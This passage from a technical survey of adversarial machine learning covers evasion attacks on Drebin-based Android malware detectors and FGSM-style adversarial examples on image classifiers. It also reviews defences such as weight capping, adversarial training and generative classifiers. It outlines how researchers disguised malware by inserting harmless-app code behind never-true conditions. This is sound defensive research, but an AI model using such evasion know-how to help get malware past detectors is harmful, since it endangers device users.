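Even with the limits on the weights, training pushes each app's score to at least 1 on the correct side, and with small weights the detector can reach that score only by using many features. The limits would achieve nothing if all the scores shrank in proportion to the weights.

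The reason for capping the weights comes from the distance formula for yes/no features. An attacker needs at least as many changes as the score divided by the largest absolute weight, which is the L-infinity norm of the weight vector. The plain SVM penalises the L2 norm, which suits defence against an attacker whose changes are measured by Euclidean length. Someone editing an app changes a few features completely, so the defender needs to keep the L-infinity norm small.

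Suppose a malicious app scores 3.8 and contains none of the features typical of harmless apps. One detector uses two such features, each with a weight of −2.5, and another uses ten, each with a weight of −0.5. In both cases, adding all of these features would lower the app's score by 5. The norms below include only these weights, and the distances are for an attacker who can change only these features.

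| | Two weights of −2.5 | Ten weights of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity norm of the weights | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 norm of the weights | 3.54 | 1.58 |
| L1 norm of the weights | 5 | 5 |
| Features the attacker must add | 2 | 8 |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 1.07 | 2.40 |
| L-infinity distance to the boundary | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Spreading the weights quadruples the number of features the attacker must add. It makes no difference to an attacker who can change every feature by a small amount, because the L-infinity distance depends on the sum of the absolute weights. The defence therefore suits permissions and system calls better than pixels or sensor readings.

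### Attacks on the list of features

Demontis and colleagues trained each detector on 30,000 apps and tested it on about 67,000 others, repeating this ten times with different random selections. They set each detector's threshold so that 1% of harmless apps would be flagged as malware. The attacker knew every weight and changed the features with the largest weights first, but could not remove anything from the manifest.

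The plain SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level only after fifteen. Sec-SVM's largest weight was 0.5, a fifth of the plain SVM's.

They also tested an older way of spreading weights, which trains 50 SVMs on random parts of the data and averages their weights. This detector's largest weight was about 1. It detected more than 96% of unmodified malware, the highest rate of any detector tested, but it was easier to evade than Sec-SVM.

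The limits chosen for Sec-SVM allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of harmless apps. The best attack therefore tended to remove suspicious code instead of adding innocent features, and removing code is harder to do without breaking the app.

Attackers who knew less needed more changes. One attacker knew only how often each feature occurred in harmless and malicious apps, and used this to make malware look more typical of harmless apps. After enough changes, the malware had almost the same features as harmless apps, so no classifier using those features could separate the two. DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to protect it from copying, had little effect on detection because it wasn't designed to fool Drebin. All the detectors still caught at least 90% of the malware it had scrambled.

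In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), Melis, Scalas and colleagues repeated the test with an attacker who could only add features. On two collections, one from 2010–2012 and one from 2014–2016, the attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool Sec-SVM.

They also measured how evenly a detector spreads its evidence within a single app, by dividing the features' average contribution by the largest. Sec-SVM's protection varied with the malware. For one sample from the Plankton family, evading Sec-SVM took 39 added features, but evading an ordinary SVM with a curved boundary took 31, because that SVM also spread its evidence fairly evenly. Across many apps, more evenly spread evidence correlated with greater robustness, so a designer can use this measure to compare detectors without simulating an attack on each.

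### How much unmodified malware the capped detector misses

Capping the weights limits how much the detector can rely on its most informative features. Demontis and colleagues report only a slight loss of detection on unmodified malware, as do Melis and colleagues.

A third study found a much larger loss in detection. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, trained both detectors on apps from 2017 and 2018. The plain SVM detected 5,330 (90%) of 5,952 malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). This gap probably overstates the loss caused by the cap, because their own implementation of Sec-SVM had some trouble converging during training. They also set the detection threshold at a score of zero rather than at a fixed false-alarm rate, so the two detectors may have had different false-alarm rates.

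### From a list of features to a working app

All these attacks except DexGuard changed only the list of zeros and ones that represents an app's features, whereas a real attacker has to change the app itself. Extracting features from an app is easy, but there is no general way to turn an altered list back into an app that has exactly those features and still works. Malware that makes money by sending text messages to premium-rate numbers, for instance, can't give up its permission to send them.

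Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack on real apps. The attacker must have a practical way to change the app, and the malware must behave as it did before. The app must also look realistic to a person inspecting it, and the change must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

Adding one feature to a real app often adds others. A system call, for example, needs valid inputs and supporting code, which have features of their own. If the attacker adds a feature with a weight of −0.5 but the supporting code adds features whose weights total +0.2, the score falls by only 0.3. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra features side-effect features.

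They prove that if no permitted change to the feature list evades the detector, then no working app can evade it either. The reverse isn't true, since a feature list that evades the detector may not correspond to any app the attacker can build. The difficulty of editing real apps might therefore have protected Drebin.

To find out, they built a program that copies code from harmless apps into malware. It starts with the 500 features that the detector most strongly associates with harmless apps. For each feature, it finds up to five pieces of code in harmless apps that contain it, along with everything the code needs to work. It inserts each piece into a nearly empty app to see which other features the piece adds, and discards any piece whose combined features look malicious.

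To disguise an app, the program ranks the pieces by how much each would lower the app's score, and selects them in order until the label changes. No piece may add more than one permission, or any permission that Android classes as dangerous. The program then inserts the pieces behind a condition that is never true, so they never run and the malware behaves as before. To stop clean-up tools from recognising the code as unused, it builds the condition from a random logic puzzle that is very hard to solve.

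Every app that the program finished building evaded its target, either the plain SVM or Sec-SVM. Editing an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The program failed to build about 10% of the apps aimed at the plain SVM and 20% of those aimed at Sec-SVM, which Pierazzi and colleagues blame on bugs in their editing software. Even if all these failures count as detections, about 86% of the malicious test apps get past Sec-SVM, either unmodified or after editing, compared with 91% for the plain SVM.

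The attacker had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade the plain SVM, as the theory predicts, but this made the attack hardly any more difficult. One piece of copied code can add many features at once, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM were similar in size and related statistics to those that evaded the plain SVM. The number of changed features is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's work when a program does the editing.

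The attacker in this experiment knew the detector's weights, so the results describe a worst case. The researchers installed and started the edited apps on a simulated phone, but relied on the design of the attack to keep the malicious functions working.

A stricter defence would be to ban negative weights, so that adding features could never make an app look more harmless. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a Windows malware detector built this way lost 13% of its detection rate on average and raised many false alarms. An attacker might also evade such a detector by inserting a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app.

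### Retraining on modified apps

Another defence is to train the detector on disguised malware, as Lowd and Meek did with spam. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) asked whether this training requires real modified apps or whether altered feature lists, which are much easier to produce, are enough.

The attackers knew which features the detector used but not its weights. One attack encrypted text in the app's code, and another hid a random selection of suspicious system calls and addresses. The other two hid all or some of the app's permission requests by writing them in a form that Drebin didn't recognise. The researchers modified 40 malicious apps, added them to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. They then tested it on 100 other modified apps. For comparison, they retrained it on feature lists altered by two standard methods.

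They ran the same tests on a deep network that used Drebin's features and had two hidden layers. The table gives the share of modified apps that each detector caught.

| Attack | Linear, before | Linear, retrained on altered lists (better method) | Linear, retrained on modified apps | Deep, before | Deep, retrained on modified apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt text | 80% | 85% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
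| Hide calls and addresses | 65% | 80% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Hide all permissions | 42% | 55% | 88% | 61% | 88% |
| Hide some permissions | 47% | 59% | 84% | 59% | 81% |

Training on altered lists was a poor substitute for training on modified apps, especially against the attacks on permissions. The methods that produced the lists flipped features without regard to what a real edit would do, so the detector learned to recognise changes that real attackers don't make. For the deep network, one of the two methods reduced detection of apps with hidden permissions from 61% to 50%.

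The deep network was harder to fool before retraining, but the linear detector improved more and ended up at least as good against all four attacks. Small differences mean little with only 100 test apps, and the paper reports the network's result against hidden permissions as 88% in one place and 77% in its summary table. Still, the results give no sign that the linear detector was at a disadvantage after retraining.

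Retraining hardly affected performance on unmodified apps, and it helped against some attacks that the detector hadn't been trained on. After retraining on apps with all their permissions hidden, the linear detector's detection rate for apps with hidden calls rose by 15 percentage points. But retraining on encrypted text gave no improvement against apps with some permissions hidden.

These attackers didn't adapt to the retrained detector, and Berger and colleagues left out the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues because it requires full knowledge of the detector. It is therefore unknown whether retraining would stop an attacker who knows the new weights and copies code from harmless apps.

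### Drebin and newer malware

Researchers are still developing attacks on these detectors. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) uses language models to attack classifiers built on Drebin's features, and *DroidBreaker* (2026) attacks detectors with modified apps that still work.

Detectors also lose accuracy without a targeted attack, as app developers adopt new system functions and malware authors change their methods. *Moirae* (2026) tested two detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One detector's accuracy fell from 92% on 2017 apps to 62% on 2021 apps, and the other's fell about as much. Neither was Drebin, but the problem affects any detector trained on old examples. *LAMDA* (2025) provides more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025, described with features based on Drebin's, so that researchers can study these changes.

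*LAMD* (2025) found that more training data from the same period helped detectors using Drebin's features recognise malware similar to the training examples, but not malware that had changed a lot. The extra examples may reinforce outdated patterns.

Drebin has outperformed some more complex detectors on apps newer than the training data. *From Signals to Behaviors* (2026) compared it with five other detectors and a new method, PRAXIS, which works out what an app's code does and judges whether that behaviour is malicious. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the newer apps, Drebin scored 82.6%. The best of the other five scored 74.1%, and the detector from *LAMD*, which uses language models, scored 60.6%. PRAXIS scored 92.2%.

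Among harmless apps that have good reason to use sensitive functions, Drebin flagged 65.2% as malware, compared with 13.0% for PRAXIS. A linear detector like Drebin adds up the evidence from each function separately, so it can't take into account how the app combines them.

*Moirae* describes another alternative, in which AI agents run each app and observe what it does. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, but it missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, partly because some malicious functions didn't activate during the test. These comparisons tested detectors on newer or unusual apps and did not include apps that attackers had edited to fool a particular detector.

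## Handwritten digits: logistic regression, deep networks and generative classifiers

Spreading the weights made Drebin harder to evade by changing a few features completely, but it gives no protection against slight changes to every feature. Images are the usual target of the second kind of attack, because every pixel can become a little lighter or darker without making the picture hard to recognise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) studied this attack on handwritten digits and argued that the arithmetic of linear classifiers also explains why deep neural networks are easy to fool, a claim other researchers have disputed.

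### Many small changes in the same direction

A digital image often stores each pixel in 8 bits, so it can't record brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that a classifier should ignore changes that small. A linear classifier can't, because small changes to many pixels add up in its score, as in the L-infinity attack from the first section. If an image has n pixels and the average absolute weight is m, an attack that changes each pixel by ε moves the score by εmn.

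The MNIST digits have 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. If every weight of a linear classifier has a size of 0.1, an attack that changes each pixel by ε = 0.25 can move the score by 19.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.7, so a classifier can pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) prove in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that this gap between adversarial and random changes exists for every linear classifier and grows with the square root of the number of features.

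The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, extends this attack to classifiers that aren't linear. Let J(x) be the loss on input x, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. For a small change η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇J(x)

where the gradient ∇J(x) lists how fast the loss rises with each feature. If no feature may move by more than ε, the attacker can choose each change separately, adding ε where the gradient is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative:

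η = ε sign(∇J(x))

For a deep network, this is the best change only to the extent that the approximation holds. For logistic regression it is exactly the best. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss and its gradient are

J(x) = ln(1 + e^(−y·score(x)))

∇J(x) = −y·w / (1 + e^(y·score(x)))

The denominator is always positive, so the attack moves each feature by ε against the sign of y times its weight. This is the L-infinity attack again, which lowers y·score(x) by ε‖w‖₁, the most the budget allows. The loss depends only on y·score(x), so no permitted change can raise the loss more.

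Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell threes from sevens. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Changes of this size are easy to see, but people can still read the digits. At the same ε, a linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

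### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training of logistic regression minimises the loss after the worst change. Substituting the reduced score into the ordinary loss gives

adversarial loss = ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y·score(x)))

Goodfellow and colleagues print the exponent as y(ε‖w‖₁ − score), which is correct only for y = +1. The version above holds for both labels.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles an L1 penalty, which keeps weights small by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But adversarial training puts the term inside the logarithm, where its effect depends on how confidently the classifier already labels the example. The table shows this effect for ε‖w‖₁ = 1, whereas an L1 penalty with coefficient ε would add 1 to the loss in every row.

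| y·score(x) | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong) | 3.05 | 4.02 | 0.97 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

Adversarial training nearly stops penalising the weights once every example is far enough from the boundary, whereas the L1 penalty keeps shrinking them. Scaling up all the weights doesn't protect examples from the attack, because ε‖w‖₁ grows in the same proportion as the score. An example stays on the correct side under attack only if its L-infinity distance to the boundary is more than ε. If no linear boundary is that far from most examples, adversarial training worsens an already poor fit.

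The L1 penalty overestimates the damage from adversarial changes even more in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained their maxout network against changes of 0.25. When they instead put an L1 penalty on its first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network got stuck with more than 5% error on the training data.

Adversarial training reduced the deep network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. FGSM is only approximate for a deep network, so a stronger attack could find more errors. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that only models with at least one hidden layer should be trained this way, because a linear model's score can't stay constant around each training example and still differ between examples. That advice is too broad for security data, since when Berger and colleagues retrained two Android malware detectors on modified apps,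 the linear one performed at least as well as the deep one.

### The dispute over linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, so small changes to the input add up in a network much as they do in a weighted sum. Before 2014, researchers usually suspected extreme nonlinearity and overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data.

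They support this with the success of FGSM, which relies on a linear approximation, and with a comparison of classifiers' mistakes. They altered digits to fool the maxout network, then tested a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which recognises a class only near a stored example, on the same digits. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. This suggests that deep networks learn something close to the linear classifier for the same data.

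Later measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict the strict version of the argument. An image and its FGSM-perturbed copy lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network was more nonlinear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. A weaker version could still hold, since the attack works if the slopes of successive pieces mostly move the score in the same direction.

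Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise three objections in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. First, adding pixels raises the score as well as the effect of the attack. The first section's example had 900 features of weight 1 and a score of 30, which gave an L-infinity distance of 0.033. Doubling the number of pixels along each side gives 3,600 features and, if the new pixels resemble the old ones, a score of 120, so the distance is still 0.033. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 to 200 pixels per side, and the changes needed to fool a linear SVM looked the same as before.

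The objection is correct for enlarged images, but part of the original argument still holds. A classifier with many features can be accurate even when each feature carries very weak evidence, and a small change can easily cancel weak evidence.

Second, some linear classifiers have no such weakness. Tanay and Griffin made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the noise, and the shortest way to change its answer was to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, so a person would agree with the new label.

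Their third objection is that attacks on linear classifiers look different from attacks on deep networks. The change that fools a linear classifier on threes and sevens is visible and resembles the average three minus the average seven, whereas the changes that fool deep networks on photographs are often invisible and look like noise.

### Too little flexibility, or a tilted boundary

Fawzi and colleagues blame classifiers that are too inflexible for the task. For two equally common classes and a linear classifier with no bias, they prove that

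average L2 distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₀‖₂ + 2MR

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average inputs of the two classes, R is the error rate and M is the largest length of any input. If the averages are close together, a linear classifier with few errors must have a boundary close to the data, however it was trained.

They illustrate this with small images that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical class and darker by the same amount in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can't detect the direction of the line but can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness. In two-by-two-pixel images with a brightness shift of 0.05, a change of length 0.1 is enough to fool it. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can detect the direction, and fooling it takes a change of length 0.71.

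The same pattern appeared when they trained SVMs to tell fours from fives. After they scaled every image to length 1, the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of the other class was 0.72.

| Classifier | Test error | Average change needed to alter the label |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Quadratic SVM | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| Cubic SVM | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| RBF SVM, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 |
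| RBF SVM, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 |

The comparison somewhat favours the flexible classifiers, because the search for the smallest change that fools a classifier can miss it when the decision boundary is curved. Deep networks are a larger difficulty, because they are very flexible and still easy to fool.

Tanay and Griffin offer a different explanation, based on the angle of the boundary. They compare other linear classifiers with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer average. Its weights are the difference between the two averages, so its boundary is as far as possible from both. The boundaries of other linear classifiers are tilted relative to this one, and the more they tilt, the smaller the change needed to move an input across.

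A classifier's boundary can tilt a long way while barely affecting ordinary accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 along one direction and one millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees toward the second direction changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of inputs. If the 9-degree boundary differs from the nearest centroid classifier's boundary only by its tilt in that direction, the larger tilt also brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

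In their tests on threes and sevens, the strength of the SVM's penalty on large weights controlled how far it tilted from the nearest centroid classifier. The tilt was only 4 degrees with the strongest penalty. With a weak one, it was 83 degrees, and the SVM had overfitted the training data and could be fooled by faint changes that looked like noise. An intermediate penalty gave the fewest errors on new images.

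This protection depends on measuring the weights in terms of raw pixels. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variance, the error fell to 1.2%, but the boundary tilted by about 86 degrees. The rescaling magnified pixels at the edge of the image that hardly ever change, and the SVM gave them very large weights.

The two explanations are compatible for linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin accept that part of the weakness comes from the limits of linear models, and attribute the rest to overfitting. They only conjecture that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of tilting.

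### The superposition account

Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose another cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition means that a network represents more internal features than it has units, so the features share units and interfere with one another. Normally only a few features are active at once and the interference is small, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them. If 40 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.5, the target rises by 1. This is again a sum of many small effects, but over features inside the network instead of pixels.

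To test the idea, they trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them, which generally made the networks easier to attack, except when features shared units in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

The evidence from a full-sized image network, ResNet18, is weaker. Gorton and Lewis measured how well a separate model could break the network's activity into features and rebuild it from them. This worked better for adversarially trained versions, an indirect sign that they had less superposition. No one knows how to change superposition directly in such a network, so the experiment couldn't test whether it causes vulnerability to adversarial examples. Superposition can't explain the vulnerability of a linear classifier, which has no hidden units.

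### Replacing the independence assumption

Some researchers expected generative classifiers, the family that includes Naive Bayes, to resist attacks better than other classifiers, because an altered three should still look unlike anything the model would generate as a seven. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a generative model, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine. It misclassified 0.88% of unaltered digits and 97.5% of those altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25, so being generative is not enough to make a classifier robust.

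Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) returned to the question in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*. Their deep Bayes classifier keeps the decision rule of Naive Bayes, but no longer calculates the probability of an image in a class by multiplying the probabilities of separate pixels. It adds a hidden code z, a short list of numbers that can capture such things as the slant and thickness of a digit. In one version, the model draws a code for the class and a neural network turns the class and code into an image:

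P(x | y) = ∫ P(x | z, y) P(z | y) dz

The pixels are independent given the class and code, but not given the class alone, because one code affects many pixels. A thick stroke, for example, darkens all the pixels along its edges.

The integral is too hard to calculate exactly, so Li and colleagues train the model as a variational autoencoder, along with a second network that generates likely codes for a given image and class. To classify an image, deep Bayes draws ten codes for each class from this network, scores how well each fits the image, and corrects for how likely the network was to generate it. The average for each class replaces the Naive Bayes product.

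They built four generative versions, which differ in how class, code and image depend on one another, and compared them with similar models that predict the label directly. All of them classified more than 98% of normal MNIST digits correctly. The generative versions were generally more robust to white-box attacks, and fooling them took larger changes to the image.

The table shows accuracy under two attacks that repeat the FGSM step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the total change within the budget. The momentum method also carries part of the previous direction into each new step. GBZ is a version in which the class and the image each depend only on the code.

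| Images and largest budget | Attack | GBZ | Other three generative versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | PGD | 30.8% | 5.5–8.9% |
| Digits, 0.3 | Momentum | 5.0% | 1.5–9.0% |
| Aeroplanes and frogs, 0.1 | PGD | 65.6% | 21.8–25.8% |
| Aeroplanes and frogs, 0.1 | Momentum | 37.6% | 14.4–16.5% |

A gradient attack can fail because the classifier's gradients are uninformative, even if the classifier isn't robust. To check for this, Li and colleagues tried attacks that don't use the classifier's own gradients. These were much less effective than PGD, which they take as a sign that the gradients were informative. But GBZ's accuracy on digits fell from 30.8% under PGD to 5.0% under a slightly different gradient attack, so the PGD result had greatly overstated its robustness.

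Deep Bayes can also reject an image that has low probability under its model. With a threshold that rejected 5% of normal training images, this method detected the altered digits once the changes reached 0.3. It failed to detect altered images of aeroplanes and frogs at 0.1, although the changes were visible and often caused misclassification.

The aeroplanes and frogs come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Li and colleagues used only two classes for their main tests because deep Bayes performed poorly on all ten. Two versions classified fewer than half of the normal images correctly. A much deeper generative model reached 72.4%, compared with 93.6% for VGG16, an ordinary network.

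Applying deep Bayes to VGG16 features instead of pixels brought accuracy to about 90%, and the combination resisted attacks better than VGG16 alone. However, the features came from a network trained to predict labels, so this is no longer a purely generative classifier.

### When the best possible classifier is robust

Even a perfect model of each class might not give a robust classifier. Richardson and Weiss (2020) study this in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* by generating images from known probability distributions. This let them calculate the best possible classifier, which, for two equally common classes, picks the class in which the image is more probable.

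They prove that its robustness depends on the symmetry of the classes. If both classes have the same small amount of random variation around well-separated patterns, the decision boundary lies far from nearly all images. If one class hardly varies in some direction and the other varies a lot, a tiny step in that direction makes an image from the first class more probable under the second. Both results hold for any number of pixels.

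Richardson and Weiss fitted models to real faces and digits and generated 15 pairs of classes from them, such as smiling and unsmiling faces. When they made the variation symmetric, fooling the best classifier for male and female faces took an average change of 3.3 in L2 norm, which visibly altered the face. After they added a small, much more variable component to each class, an almost invisible change of 0.9 was enough.

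They then trained ordinary classifiers on the symmetric images. For smiling faces, the average change needed was 3.14 for the best possible classifier, 2.23 for an RBF SVM, 0.86 for a convolutional network and 0.58 for a linear SVM. The linear SVM did badly because the best boundary was curved.

The convolutional network was easy to fool on all 15 pairs, even though a robust and accurate classifier existed. Making it wider or deeper didn't help, nor did training it on up to a million images. This suggests that deep networks are vulnerable because of the training method rather than too little flexibility or training data.

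### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have made generative classifiers accurate on colour photographs. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that adds random noise to the image and uses the diffusion model to predict that noise, once for each possible class. The prediction should be most accurate when the assumed class is correct. The classifier repeats this at different noise levels and picks the class with the smallest average squared error. This error approximates the negative logarithm of P(x | y), so when the classes are equally common, picking the smallest error is again an application of Bayes' theorem.

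Before classifying, the method also adjusts the image to make it more probable under the model. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, it classified 75.67% of images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by 8/255 (about 0.03), 4.77 percentage points better than the best adversarially trained network at the time. It led by more than 30 points against kinds of changes that the adversarially trained networks had not been trained on. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) also found that a diffusion classifier resisted FGSM and PGD better than three ordinary networks.

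Robustness results for diffusion models need careful checking. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Its reported accuracy under attack was 71.29%, but Chen and colleagues measured 44.53% when they attacked it with exact gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, and that PGD with gradients averaged over many random draws is more effective. Its own tests cover cleaning methods like DiffPure. Chen and colleagues supplied AutoAttack with exact gradients and found that these varied little between random draws. This makes their 75.67% result more credible, though a stronger attack could still lower it.

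Adversarial training remains the main approach in practice. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, all rely on it. The paper uses diffusion models only during training, which avoids the extra computation that a diffusion classifier needs for every image.

### Plain Naive Bayes on pixels

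None of these experiments attacked plain Naive Bayes on images. The results for deep Bayes and diffusion classifiers don't apply to Naive Bayes, because those classifiers don't make its independence assumption. Li and colleagues note that Naive Bayes spam filters are known to be fragile. When pixels are only black or white, Naive Bayes is a linear classifier, so it is subject to the limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved.

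Gaussian Naive Bayes can be robust or fragile, depending on the variances. If the classes are equally common and all pixels share a single variance in both classes, its weights are proportional to the difference between the class averages. It is then the nearest centroid classifier, which is the least vulnerable linear classifier by Tanay and Griffin's measure.

That changes if each pixel has its own variance, even when the variance is the same in both classes. Suppose one pixel differs by 0.5 between the class averages and has a standard deviation of 0.25, so its weight is 8. A classifier that uses only this pixel misclassifies 15.9% of images, and the L2 distance from an average image to the boundary is 0.25. A second, independent pixel differs by only 0.01 but has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its weight is 100. Using both pixels lowers the error to 13.2%, but it also cuts the distance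 to 0.025, a tenth of what it was. The second pixel tilts the boundary in the same way that Tanay and Griffin did by rescaling pixels.

Variances that differ between the classes can be worse. Suppose a pixel has the same average in both classes but a standard deviation of 0.001 in one and 0.2 in the other. A classifier using only this pixel switches its label when the pixel moves 0.0033 from the average, less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. A move of 0.01 shifts the log-odds by 50, enough to outweigh almost any evidence from the rest of the image. This can happen even if the independence assumption is true and the variances are exactly right, since the same asymmetry makes Richardson and Weiss's best possible classifier fragile. Setting a minimum variance for every pixel limits the effect, a precaution that Tanay and Griffin also mention for rescaled images.

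## Two Gaussian classes: what robustness costs a linear classifier

Richardson and Weiss worked out the best possible classifier for artificial images whose distribution they knew. For a simpler artificial task, where each class follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, theorists can also calculate the lowest error any classifier could reach under attack.

### The lowest possible error under attack

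In the standard version, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature xᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean yμᵢ and standard deviation σ, and the features are independent within each class, as Naive Bayes assumes. Because the variances are equal, Gaussian Naive Bayes is a linear classifier with weights proportional to μᵢ. No other classifier makes fewer errors on unaltered inputs.

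Any linear classifier with weights w and no bias labels an input correctly when y·score(x) is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. An attacker who may change each feature by up to ε lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. If Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, then

robust error = Q[(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂)]

The best robust weights make this fraction as large as possible. Each weight should have the same sign as its mean, which turns the numerator into Σ|wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). A feature whose mean is smaller than ε can only reduce this sum, so its weight should be zero. For the other features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best weights are proportional to |μᵢ| − ε. The solution is therefore to shrink every mean toward zero by the budget and drop the small ones:

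wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

lowest robust error = Q(‖w‖₂/σ)

A curved boundary wouldn't help. The attacker can shift all the inputs of a class by the same amount, moving each mean toward zero by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than ε. The shifted classes are Gaussian with means w and −w, and even the best classifier for them has an error of Q(‖w‖₂/σ). Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give a general form of this result that covers correlated features and other norms. They credit it to Arjun Bhagoji and others, who proved it in 2019.

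### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose σ is 1, one feature has a mean of 2, and a hundred others have a mean of 0.2. The squared means add up to 4 + 100 × 0.04 = 8, so the weak features together carry as much evidence as the strong one. Naive Bayes uses all of it and misclassifies Q(8/√8) ≈ 0.2% of unaltered inputs.

The absolute means add up to 22, and the weak features account for 20 of that. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker lowers the average of y·score(x) from 8 to 8 − 0.25 × 22 = 2.5, and the error rises to Q(2.5/√8) = 19%. The best robust classifier uses only the strong feature, because the weak features' means are smaller than the budget. It misclassifies 2.3% of unaltered inputs and 4.0% of attacked ones.

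| Budget | Naive Bayes | Strong feature alone | Best robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 18.8% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.4 | 61.1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

At an attack budget of 0.4, Naive Bayes does worse than chance, because the attack makes the average of y·score(x) negative. At 0.1, the best robust classifier keeps all the features, with weights of 1.9 and 0.1, and misclassifies only 0.35% of unaltered inputs. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs only slightly when the budget is small, but by about two percentage points once the budget exceeds 0.2.

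Spreading the weights protected Drebin, but against small changes to every feature it is a liability.

Dan and colleagues show that accuracy without an attacker can completely hide this weakness. In one of their tasks, each of d features has a mean of 6/√d. In another, a single feature has a mean of 6 and the others have a mean of zero. With σ = 1, both tasks are equally easy without an attacker, and the best classifier mislabels fewer than one in a million inputs. In the first task, an attacker with a budget of 6/√d can erase the difference between the classes, so no classifier does better than chance. In the second, the same budget leaves the error below one in a million if d is large.

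### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that every accurate classifier is fragile on a similar task, however it was trained. In this task, one strong feature equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are normal with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If η = 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 features, each of these features is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

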